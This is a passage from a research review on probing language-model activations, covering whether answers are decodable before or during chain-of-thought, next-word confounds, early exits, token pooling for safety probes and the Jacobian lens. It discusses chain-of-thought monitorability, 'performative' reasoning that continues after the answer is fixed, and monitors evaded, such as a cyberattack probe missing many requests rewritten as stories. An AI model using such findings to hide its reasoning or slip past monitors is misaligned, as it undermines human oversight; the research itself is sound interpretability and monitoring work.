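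Different controls may also explain some of the contrast. In Why2Speak, many of the examples where the model should speak were constructed differently from those where it should stay silent. A probe tested on all the examples together could detect this difference instead of the decision, so Mendi and Bent also tested within groups of similar conversations. The score before reasoning then fell close to the text baseline. They also chose the layer without using the test examples. The tool-call study combined two BFCL collections and had neither a text baseline nor a test within each collection. With the same controls, its early AUROC might be lower, though probably still above chance.

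On full conversations, Why2Speak found a modest signal beyond the text baseline in the vectors before the reasoning, so it does not show that an early signal is always absent. Its main results come from reconstructed three-line conversations, and its analysis across the reasoning used only 196 examples.

As models improve, they will likely be able to make more choices before their first reasoning token, possibly including some that Qwen3-8B has to work out in text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps.

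Researchers could test for such an early decision more directly than any of these studies did. They could patch only the vectors at the end of the prompt, using a donor prompt that leads to the opposite action, and then let the model reason without further intervention. If the final action matched the donor's, those vectors would have influenced the outcome. Repeating the test with the reasoning text held fixed would show whether the vectors affected the action through the written reasoning or independently of it.

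## Answers during reasoning: the final choice or the next word

A probe trained to predict the final answer from a chain of thought may instead detect the word the model is about to write. Models write down possible answers as they reason, and just before a model writes "Paris", the vector at that position has to carry whatever the model needs to produce that word. If Paris is also the final answer, the probe will do well there, even if the model is only mentioning Paris as one option among several. Probes on the prompt largely avoid this problem.

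Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this confound at places where a model is about to name a wrong candidate. The next candidate differs from the final answer there, so a probe that decodes only the next word will fail to predict the answer.

### One position, two targets

Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles, such as chains of rules, in which one of several candidates is correct. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning and then its answer, and the researchers kept only the correct responses. If the first candidate mentioned in a response was wrong, they took the token just before that mention, which gave them 353 examples.

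They trained two readers of the same kind on the vectors at these tokens, one to predict the next candidate named and the other to predict the final answer. Each reader compares the vector with an embedding of each candidate and picks the best match.

The two targets need different chance levels. With five candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right one time in five. The next candidate is always a wrong one in these examples, so a reader that had learned only to rule out the right answer would be correct one time in four. Han and colleagues subtract the matching chance level from each accuracy and call the difference the emission gap:

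$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \left(A_{\text{next}} - \overline{\tfrac{1}{K-1}}\right) - \left(A_{\text{final}} - \overline{\tfrac{1}{K}}\right)$$

Here *A* is accuracy, *K* is the number of candidates, and the bars mean averages over the puzzles. For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives

$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 = 0.697$$

which matches the published 0.696 to within rounding. The reader almost always identified the candidate about to be named and hardly ever did better than chance on the answer.

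Even the remaining 0.035 may not reflect any information about the final answer. A reader that identified the next candidate could exclude it and guess among the rest, which would raise its accuracy on the final answer from 0.186 to about 0.234.

The same reader could predict the final answer when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. Two tokens after the mention, accuracy had fallen to 0.389. Someone who probed only one token before the answer could easily have reported a strong decision signal.

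Layer 32 is the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B, so a high score for the next candidate is expected there. The researchers therefore repeated the test at earlier layers and ran it on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model and layer | Next candidate | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 16 | 0.204 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 20 | 0.906 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 24 | 0.946 | 0.196 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 28 | 0.966 | 0.204 |
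| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 32 | 0.966 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 32 | 0.867 | 0.240 |

The next word can be decoded well before the last layer, while decoding of the final answer stays near chance throughout. Llama's emission gap is 0.575. Qwen3.5-4B had a gap of 0.511 on a public set of logic puzzles, but some of the positions measured came after the model had already stated the answer.

### What a planted signal can test

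A reader might score near chance because the vector contains no answer or because the reader is too weak to find it. To test the reader's sensitivity, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's embedding to every vector and retrained the reader. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy on the final answer was 0.975 at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth of that strength, and 0.249 at about a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 without the added embedding. In Llama, the score without the added embedding was 0.240, which fell between the scores at the two weaker strengths (0.217 and 0.289).

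The reader would therefore have detected a fairly weak signal of this kind. But it compares vectors with candidate embeddings, so an added embedding is probably about the easiest signal for it to find. The model could instead store the answer along another direction, or as a position in the list ("the third candidate") rather than a name, and the test with the planted signal doesn't show whether the reader would detect either.

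In a side experiment on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, a reader based on the text of the options failed to recover even a planted signal. When the researchers instead used a fixed code for each option's position, the reader recovered the planted code every time at full strength and 88.2% of the time at a tenth of that strength. On the unmodified vector at the end of the prompt, it scored 0.266, not significantly different from chance (0.250). This result rules out little beyond a strong signal in this code at one layer.

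*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports the same limit in a different setting. Its test reliably detected an injected linear signal only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real data, and the paper makes no claim about weaker signals.

### The opposite order on MMLU

In another experiment, Han and colleagues found that the model's final answer was easier to decode than the next option letter it would mention. They gave MMLU questions to Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and used attention probes, which learn how to weight and combine the vectors of all the tokens so far. They tested every position in the reasoning where the next letter mentioned differed from the final answer. At layer 22, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 0.628, and the next-letter probe beat its baseline by 0.230.

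The sizes of these two gains aren't directly comparable because the final answer stays the same throughout a response, while the next letter keeps changing. Even the best single guess per question would match the next letter only 57.7% of the time. Still, the probe clearly picked up information about the model's choice. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%. It also beat its baseline by 0.402 at positions before any option letter had appeared in the reasoning.

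The researchers can't say what reversed the order, because the model, the task, the positions and the reader all changed at once. They tried to separate two of these factors by running two models on both tasks with the same method, but the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. For Qwen3-8B, the probes' final training loss was about the same as for uniform guessing, so the researchers did not calculate accuracies. They note that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is missing.

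In an exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, the final answer was again more decodable than the next word, by 0.356 at layer 19, although some of the run's preliminary training checks had failed. The same model had shown the opposite order on DecisionDepth, so a difference between models is unlikely to fully explain why the order varies.

The difficulty of the tasks may matter more. A model can often answer an MMLU question immediately, so it can already have an answer when it discusses the options. On DecisionDepth, Llama was at chance when it had to answer without reasoning. For Qwen3.5-4B, even readers with up to 6.3 million parameters could not recover an answer from the vectors before the reasoning began. When the model names its first wrong candidate, it may not have solved the puzzle yet. If so, the low score for the final answer is correct, and the experiment shows what a probe reads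 when the model has not yet made a decision.

None of this shows what the model uses, because the study's causal tests failed validation or were only exploratory. In one test, the researchers steered the vectors towards a different candidate. As a check, they also steered at the place where the model states its answer. This should have changed the answer but didn't in any of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from the steering.

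The researchers then replaced the whole layer-20 vector just before one candidate's name with the vector from just before another candidate's name. The model wrote the other name 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, about the same rate as with no replacement. The change of name is close to guaranteed, since that vector has to carry the next word. It is more interesting that the final answer rarely changed, but the researchers had not decided in advance how small a change would count as no effect.

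### Easy questions and early answers

The best-known evidence for early answers comes from much larger models. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought: an attention probe, a prompt that forces the model to answer immediately, and a monitor, which is another language model that reads only the text.

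On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started much less accurate and improved gradually. In DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. This difference varied less between the benchmarks in GPT-OSS (0.435 and 0.227).

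Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in text after its answer has become predictable. But part of the gap on MMLU arises because the monitor was instructed not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" unless the text clearly favoured an option. A monitor allowed to solve easy questions would have predicted many answers immediately.

The probe's success isn't easily explained by it detecting the next word instead of the final choice. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe gave the model's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. In one of these responses, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change. If the probe had been tracking the option about to be named, its prediction would have changed with each option.

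These results depend heavily on combining tokens. Averaged over positions in the response, the attention probe was 87.98% accurate for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, while a linear probe on a single token reached 31.85%, barely above the 28% expected by chance. A control attention probe trained on random labels stayed at chance. The answer therefore seems to be readable at some tokens but not most.

Forced answers show that the model can answer from the text so far, but it may do the necessary computation only after being prompted to answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also gives reason not to treat an early probe result as a commitment. In its arithmetic tasks, the model's own preferred answer usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning.

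### Short foresight on tasks with several steps

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested 12 tasks with a small nonlinear probe on single tokens. In the Parity task, the model counts through a sequence in writing to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. When Qwen3-32B had one digit left to check, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, about the same as guessing. Directly after the last digit, this rose to 0.94.

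The whole sequence was in the prompt, so the model could in principle have looked one digit ahead, but the probe found no sign that it had. Xu and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly support the next step and contain no precise plan for the rest.

On MMLU and a test of common sense, their probe did find an early signal, but its predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. The researchers therefore describe the signal as a rough impression. A weak probe would also produce this shortfall, as the difference between single-token and attention probes in DeepSeek-R1 suggests.

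Experiments on arithmetic give a similar result, with better causal evidence. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) uses problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Before Qwen2.5-7B began to reason, the best linear probe identified A only 17.9% of the time and B 50.5%. During the reasoning, linear probes could decode both almost perfectly, generally a few tokens before the model wrote the value.

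That timing alone can't distinguish computing a value from preparing to write it, and in this task the two may well coincide. The researchers also patched vectors from another problem into the run. Once the model had written its reasoning, patching the vectors of the reasoning steps could change the final answer, but patching those of the original problem could not. The answer therefore depended on the written reasoning, and no stored answer from the prompt overrode it.

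### A sudden jump in confidence

A model may also settle on an answer abruptly partway through. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence *p* in it. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If confidence is 0.20 without reasoning and 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92 after the first three sentences, the boundary is the second sentence, where confidence increases most. Every response has a largest increase, so the existence of a boundary is not evidence by itself. The size of the increase is better evidence. In GPT-OSS-20B on competition maths, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

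The boundary came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma 4 26B and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after it "epiphenomenal" because it leaves the forced answer essentially unchanged, even when the model writes that it is rechecking its work. These figures exclude questions that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning.

To compare the reasoning before and after the boundary, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on harder maths problems. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its answer 61% of the time if the changes were in the text up to the boundary and 95% of the time if they were after it. With 50% changed, the rates were 27% and 72%.

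A simpler explanation for part of this difference is that the boundary sentence may often be the one where the model first writes its answer. When forced to answer, the model could then copy that answer from the text, and changing numbers up to that point could change the answer itself. Comparing the boundary with the first written mention of the answer would show how often confidence jumps before the model writes the answer.

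Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, placed the turning point later. When they corrupted individual steps, the effect on the model's confidence peaked 70–85% of the way through the chain. Their chains were short, with about six steps in the maths problems, and they used different models, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict. They also found another case of a model failing to use information it encoded: a probe decoded the nesting depth of brackets from Gemma 2 9B's vectors with 82% accuracy, but the model solved none of the bracket problems.

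### Stopping when the answer is readable

A developer can save computation by stopping the reasoning early if the rest won't change the answer. Boppana et al. and Scalena et al. both used their attention probes for such early exits. The last column compares accuracy after an early exit with accuracy after the full reasoning.

| Model and test | When the reasoning stops | Tokens saved | Accuracy retained |
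|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | Probe is 95% confident | 68% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | Probe is 80% confident | 50% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, competition maths | One "final answer" prediction | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, competition maths | Five in a row | 26% | 98% |

The DeepSeek-R1 experiments measure the accuracy of the probe's own answer. In the GPT-OSS experiments, the probe is used only to determine when to stop reasoning, and the model then answers. That probe was trained on competition maths and did less well on some other tasks. On logic puzzles, it saved only 6% of the tokens, while accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

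Xu and colleagues used their early signal to skip the reasoning altogether. Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16.2% of common-sense questions and never on Parity, and average accuracy fell by 0.03 points. Across all tasks, however, it skipped only 2.8% of the reasoning.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the chance that the model's current answer is correct from the chance that its eventual answer will be. An early exit helps only if the current answer is more likely to be correct than the eventual one. A probe that predicts eventual success isn't quite enough to decide when to exit, because it can give a high probability while the current answer is still wrong.

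Repeated agreement among answers is also an unsafe signal for stopping. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined methods that repeatedly force the model to answer and stop its reasoning when recent answers match. These stops far more often locked in a wrong answer that the model would have corrected than preserved a right one. Forcing an answer can produce the same placeholder repeatedly while the calculation is unfinished. A method that reads the model's confidence at natural breaks in the reasoning did better, using 28% fewer tokens and losing as little as 0.3 points.

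### Guilty or innocent

When a model judges a legal case, a probe can track which way it leans during its reasoning as well as its final verdict. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to judge invented criminal cases in a five-day project for ARENA, an AI safety training programme. In one case, police find 47 grams of cocaine in a man's flat. The law presumes an intent to sell above 28 grams, but he says he bought in bulk for his own use.

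After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers inserted "VERDICT:" and compared the scores of "innocent" and "guilty". In the cocaine case, the scores shifted towards guilty after a sentence about the quantity and the drug paraphernalia, then back towards neutral after one about the defendant's explanation. In some cases the higher-scoring verdict changed late in the reasoning, which is evidence against a verdict fixed at the start.

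They then trained six kinds of probe to predict this balance from the model's vectors, without inserting anything. The table shows how often each probe, trained on the last third of each chain of thought, picked the right side on new cases at its best layer.

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 0.95 |
| Small neural network on averaged vectors | 0.81 |
| Linear, on averaged vectors | 0.72 |
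| Maximum of rolling averages | 0.50 |
| Attention-like probe using maxima | 0.33 |
| Linear, with a moving average | 0.24 |

JeaniceK and colleagues summarise this as success for attention probes and failure for the others. Calling the small neural network a failure is too strong, and the linear probe reached 0.85 when it trained on every sentence. But the linear probe's 0.72 may be lower than it would have scored by always choosing one side. The researchers suspect that the weakest probes always predicted the same side. If that side was right 24% of the time, always choosing the other would have scored 76%.

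The attention probe clearly beats that figure, but it was trained on only 16 cases and did poorly to moderately on other kinds of judgement. The experiment also needs a text baseline, which it lacks, because the reasoning often states which way the evidence points. The next-word confound applies too, because the model writes phrases such as "leaning towards innocent" as it reasons. A two-target test just before those words could show whether the probe tracks the balance of the case or the next word.

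## Grid-world agents: finding the layer and token to probe

In the legal-case experiment, a probe's success depended largely on how it combined tokens. Researchers therefore can't learn much from a failed probe until they have a way to choose which layer and token to probe.

The thorough solution is a full sweep, in which researchers train a separate probe for every layer and token position. Lugoloobi and colleagues could do this because they tested only a few template tokens at the end of the prompt. A model with 40 layers and a chain of thought of 18,000 tokens would need 720,000 probes. The 500th token also differs from chain to chain, so a probe for "position 500" would have nothing consistent to learn. Labeling can also take a lot of compute. If the label is the answer the model would give when stopped at a token, researchers have to run the model again for every token they label.

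### Common shortcuts

Most researchers probe a layer near the middle of the model. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) supports this choice for a multilingual benchmark of text tasks, where the best layer was around 70% of the way through Qwen3 models and near 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

Some researchers probe a token at a fixed position, such as the last prompt token, or one chosen by its content, such as the last token of a name. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best place to detect a false answer was the token containing the exact answer. However, finding that token requires the correct answer, which a monitor doesn't have.

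The alternative is pooling, which combines all the tokens into one score. If *h*ⱼ is the vector at token *j* and *w* holds the probe's weights, the main options are:

| Method | Score for a text of *n* tokens |
|---|---|
| Last token | *w*·*h*ₙ |
| Mean | average of *w*·*h*ⱼ over all tokens |
| Maximum | largest *w*·*h*ⱼ |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest average of *w*·*h*ⱼ over any window of fixed length |
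| Attention | weighted average, with weights that the probe learns |

The evidence is mixed on whether it is best to probe the last token or to use mean or maximum pooling across tokens. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the last token did significantly better than pooling in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. Maximum pooling was at a disadvantage, though, because it applied a direction fitted at the last token to every other token. Mean pooling did slightly better than the last token on sentiment, perhaps because reviewers express their opinion throughout a review.

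By contrast, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes on the last token consistently did poorly. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Attention and mean pooling were among the best methods. They suggest this is because the label often depends on every token in the conversation. Since the last token can attend to all of them, a better explanation may be that the model's task doesn't require it to summarize the stakes there. Another possible cause is that the probes were trained on synthetic conversations and tested on other datasets, where the texts may have ended differently.

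The best choice of token also depends on the amount of training data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared methods on the last 64 tokens of true and false statements in three Qwen2.5 models. With 100 labelled examples, probing the last token gave the lowest error. With 10,000, learning a weight for each token did better in all three models. This makes sense because a probe that also has to learn which tokens matter needs more examples.

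The choice of token sometimes hardly matters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared probes at three tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, and found that their directions were nearly the same.

### Attention probes

An attention probe learns two vectors. One, *v*, scores each token as an ordinary linear probe would. The other, *q*, determines how much each score counts:

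$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j\,(v \cdot h_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot h_k}}$$

The weights α are positive and sum to one. If *q* is zero, they are all equal and the probe reduces to the mean. Because the weights depend on the vectors, the score is not a fixed weighted sum of their entries, so a successful attention probe doesn't show that a linear probe could decode the decision at any single token.

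McKenzie and colleagues give an example where the weights cause an error. In a prompt about a signal jammer, "jammer" had a high score, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave its attention probes a learned preference for early or late tokens and up to eight heads, each with its own *q* and *v*. Averaging over tokens usually beat using the last token on one group of datasets, and the reverse was true on another. Attention probes roughly matched the better method in each case, so they are a reasonable default when nobody knows which tokens carry the signal.

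### Very long prompts

Pooling is harder when the relevant text is a tiny part of the prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then hid attack requests among large amounts of code.

| Probe | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
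|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Sum of maxima from 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

If an attack takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, the mean gives those tokens about 0.01% of the total weight. Even an attention probe that weights each of them 150 times as heavily as an ordinary token gives them only 1.6%. Taking a maximum avoids this dilution, but a long prompt has far more harmless tokens, any one of which could score high.

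The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes the highest attention-weighted average across all ten-token windows. It performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. Kramár and colleagues attribute the ordinary attention probe's problem to triggering too often on long prompts, but in their results it raised no false alarms on those prompts and missed most attacks.

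These findings informed the probes that Google uses in Gemini. Even with better pooling, the selected probe missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

Kramár and colleagues used a single middle layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, and accuracy fell only slowly in later layers. Both teams worked mostly on how to combine tokens.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

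Pooling still requires labels and training. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict where a probe will work before training one. Their method starts with the words a vector makes the model likely to produce.

The simplest way to find these words is to apply the unembedding matrix at an earlier layer, as Yan and Marín did. This method, called the logit lens, assumes that earlier layers store a concept in the same direction as the final layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models.

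The Jacobian lens first translates the vector into the final layer's format:

1. Take the vector at one token and layer, and calculate how a tiny change to it would change the final-layer vectors at that token and later ones. The result is a matrix called the Jacobian.
2. Average this matrix over many tokens and prompts, so that it reflects the vector's usual effect and not its effect in one context.
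3. Multiply the vector of interest by the averaged matrix, then apply the unembedding matrix as usual.

In symbols, with *J* for the averaged matrix at layer *ℓ* and *W* for the unembedding matrix,

$$\text{lens}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's final rescaling step, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Leaving out *J* gives the logit lens. Suppose layer 15 stores "left" along (0, 1), and later layers turn this into (1, 0), which the unembedding matrix maps to "left". The logit lens can't detect "left" at layer 15 because the two directions are orthogonal, but the Jacobian lens can because *J* maps (0, 1) to (1, 0).

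Dimofte and colleagues define the loudness of a topic as the logarithm of the total probability that the lens gives to a set of words *V* about it:

$$\text{loudness}(h) = \log \sum_{u \in V} \text{lens}_\ell(h)_u$$

If direction words receive half of the probability, their loudness is log 0.5, or about −0.69, and the maximum is 0. For GPT-OSS-20B, the set of direction words contained 446 tokens, including variants such as ".left" and translations such as "derecha". Computing loudness requires no labels once the lens has been fitted to a model.

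### Reading the next move

GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to guide an agent around walls to a goal on grids from 5×5 to 15×15. At each step, the model wrote out its reasoning and then chose up, down, left or right. To label a token, Dimofte and colleagues cut off the reasoning at that point and forced the model to choose a move. They then trained probes to predict that move from the token's vector.

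The table gives the balanced accuracy of linear probes trained on tokens chosen at random, regardless of loudness. Guessing would score 0.25. For the first two columns, the researchers tested the probes on the 20 loudest tokens in each GPT-OSS chain and the 60 loudest in each Qwen chain. For the last column, they tested them on one token per sentence.

| Tokens tested | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B, one per sentence |
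|---|---|---|---|
| Loudest by Jacobian lens | 0.751 | 0.432 | 0.570 |
| Loudest by logit lens | 0.698 | 0.421 | 0.551 |
| Random | 0.655 | 0.347 | 0.509 |
| End-of-sentence punctuation | – | – | 0.518 |

The same probes did best on tokens chosen by the Jacobian lens. On punctuation, where models sometimes collect information about a sentence, they did barely better than on a random token. But a probe trained on punctuation reached 0.580 there, close to the 0.606 of a probe trained and tested on loud tokens. So punctuation tokens do encode the move, apparently in a format that the other probes don't decode well.

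The loudness of a word set also seems specific to the set's topic. Dimofte and colleagues built a second word set for the contents of the grid, such as walls, and its loudness didn't predict how well probes could decode the move. Probes for the contents of individual cells barely worked anywhere, so the method has succeeded for only one kind of information so far.

### Position and layer

The researchers then trained probes at nearly every layer on the same loud and random tokens. The table shows some results for linear probes in GPT-OSS-20B.

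| Layer | Loud tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.578 |
| 9 | 0.755 | 0.619 |
| 12 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| 15 (loudest) | 0.800 | 0.656 |
| 17 (best) | 0.818 | 0.668 |
| 22 | 0.795 | 0.640 |

The choice of token mattered more than the choice of layer. Probes on loud tokens scored 0.693 at their worst layer, layer 6, which was still better than probes on random tokens at their best layer. The loudest layer was close to the best one, but Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that it was no real improvement on layer 12, the halfway point.

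In Qwen, the layer mattered more. Linear accuracy on loud tokens ranged from 0.347 in the early layers to about 0.51 at layers 19 and 27, a difference as large as the gap between loud and random tokens at layer 27. But from layer 15 on, it stayed between 0.456 and 0.507. For both models, it seems that any layer from the middle onwards will do, and that the choice of token then has the larger effect.

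The score of 0.696 at layer 3 also suggests that some of the advantage comes from the written words. A token such as "LEFT" is loud, and a probe can predict a move to the left just by recognising it. Dimofte and colleagues therefore removed every direction word and the two tokens on either side of it. At layer 15 of GPT-OSS, accuracy still rose with loudness as measured by the Jacobian lens, but no longer with loudness as measured by the logit lens.

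This rules out the simplest explanation, but the text can still reveal the move. Many of the loudest remaining tokens are coordinates and arrows, as in "(1,7) -> (2,7)", which describes a step down. A direction word may also follow three or more tokens later, so part of the next-word confound remains. A text baseline given only the preceding words would show how much the vectors add. Loud tokens may also tend to come late in the reasoning, when the model's choice is more settled. Comparing them with random tokens from the same part of the chain would control for this.

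To check the labels, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the goal lay to the agent's left or right, a label they took from the grid rather than from the model. At layer 15, linear probes scored 0.884 on loud tokens and 0.792 on random ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The result therefore doesn't depend on labels from forced answers, although the side of the goal often matches the next move.

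### Where to probe, but not what the answer is

The Jacobian lens was poor at reading the move itself. When Dimofte and colleagues used the highest-scoring of the four moves as the prediction, balanced accuracy was 0.266 in GPT-OSS at layer 15 and 0.332 in Qwen at layer 27. In the middle layers of GPT-OSS, the top-scoring move was "DOWN" for 73–88% of tokens.

Loudness can still be useful because it sums the probabilities the lens gives to all direction words. This total may be the same whether the model is about to go left or right, and it can still rise when the model computes its next step, despite a general bias towards "DOWN". Unlike the lens alone, a trained probe can learn to correct for that bias.

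Dimofte and colleagues make no causal claims. The Jacobian describes a vector's average effect on the output over many contexts, so a token's high loudness doesn't show that the model used its vector to choose a particular move. Patching loud and random tokens from runs that lead to different moves would test whether it did.

### How far to trust the lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They argue that models hold a small set of concepts in a common format that many later computations can use, and that the lens can identify many of these concepts even when the model never writes them. The lens's readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it finds only concepts that match a single token.

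*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, calls the causal experiments the paper's most convincing part. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to identify France before it can answer "Paris". Replacing the direction for France with another country's can change the answer, and in the layers between the two steps this works better than replacing the direction for Paris. The reviewer reproduced some of this work on Qwen 3.6 27B, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and to report others that aren't there.

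An independent attempt failed to show that the Jacobian lens outperforms the logit lens in GPT-2 small and medium. The logit lens was better at identifying the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It also did better on words up to five tokens ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have had an advantage. Fitting the Jacobian lens on five times as much text didn't help.

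This is good evidence that the Jacobian lens isn't better on every model, but weaker evidence against the grid results, because GPT-2 is much smaller and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on it. The GPT-2 test also measured how well each lens predicts words, while loudness only requires ranking tokens by their relevance to a topic. Dimofte and colleagues tested that use directly, though with one task and two models.

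### Comparing probes with the text

A method for choosing tokens is useful to a monitor only if the vectors reveal more than the text does. On nine tasks that involve analysing a model's reasoning, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) compared linear and attention probes, a probe on sparse-autoencoder features, a word-frequency classifier, and GPT-5.2 reading the text. No method was best on every task, but one of the probes or the word-frequency classifier beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine.

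One task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. All the probes had an AUROC above 0.90, even when they were trained on different subjects from the test questions, while GPT-5.2 almost always predicted that the reasoning was about to end. The researchers balanced the examples by length because a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting how much the model had already written.

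Across the main tasks, the word-frequency classifier and the attention probes both did well on unfamiliar data. A probe that beats a language model reading the same text may therefore still be relying on vocabulary, so a text classifier is a harder baseline to beat than the language model.

### Which part of the layer

After choosing a layer and token, researchers can choose which vector to probe. Most use the residual stream. Probing the attention and feed-forward outputs separately shows what each adds at that layer, which helps locate where information enters the residual stream.

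Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, probed Gemma-2-9B in a game where the model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Some prompts add that choosing 3 causes pain, and others that choosing 2 brings pleasure. Linear probes at the last prompt token separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, starting with the attention output of layer 0, the first layer, and the residual stream immediately after that layer. This is expected when the last token is the same in both kinds of prompt.

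The prompts also stated how intense the feeling was, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the best R² for predicting this intensity at the last token.

| Vector | Pain | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the layer | 0.652 | 0.641 |
| Attention output | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.696 | 0.808 |

Intensity was easier to read from what a layer added to the residual stream than from the stream itself, perhaps because the stream also holds much unrelated information. Token position mattered here too. The best R² for pleasure in the residual stream was 0.641 at the last token and 0.813 one token earlier.

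These scores show only how well the probes fit their training data, since Bianco and Shiller didn't test them on held-out prompts. The templates give only 18 variants for each feeling, far fewer than the 3,584 entries in each vector. Their word-count baseline is also hard to believe. It had an AUROC of 0.259, which they convert to 0.741 by reversing its predictions. But every prompt contains either "pain" or "pleasure", so a working word-count classifier should score 1.

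The causal tests showed only weak effects. Bianco and Shiller measured how far the model's score for "2" exceeded its score for "3", which was 1.25 without intervention. Steering the attention output of layer 14 moved this margin by up to about 2 in either direction, compared with about 1 for the residual stream after the same layer. These effects required very large steering strengths, and small ones had almost no effect. Removing the pain–pleasure direction from the attention output of layer 14 left the margin unchanged.

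Steering the attention output is equivalent to steering the residual stream just before the feed-forward part, so its stronger effect doesn't mean that attention output influences the answer through a separate path. The difference must come from the feed-forward part's response or from the slightly different directions used at the two places. Bianco and Shiller examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so the vectors that matter most for the choice may be in later layers.
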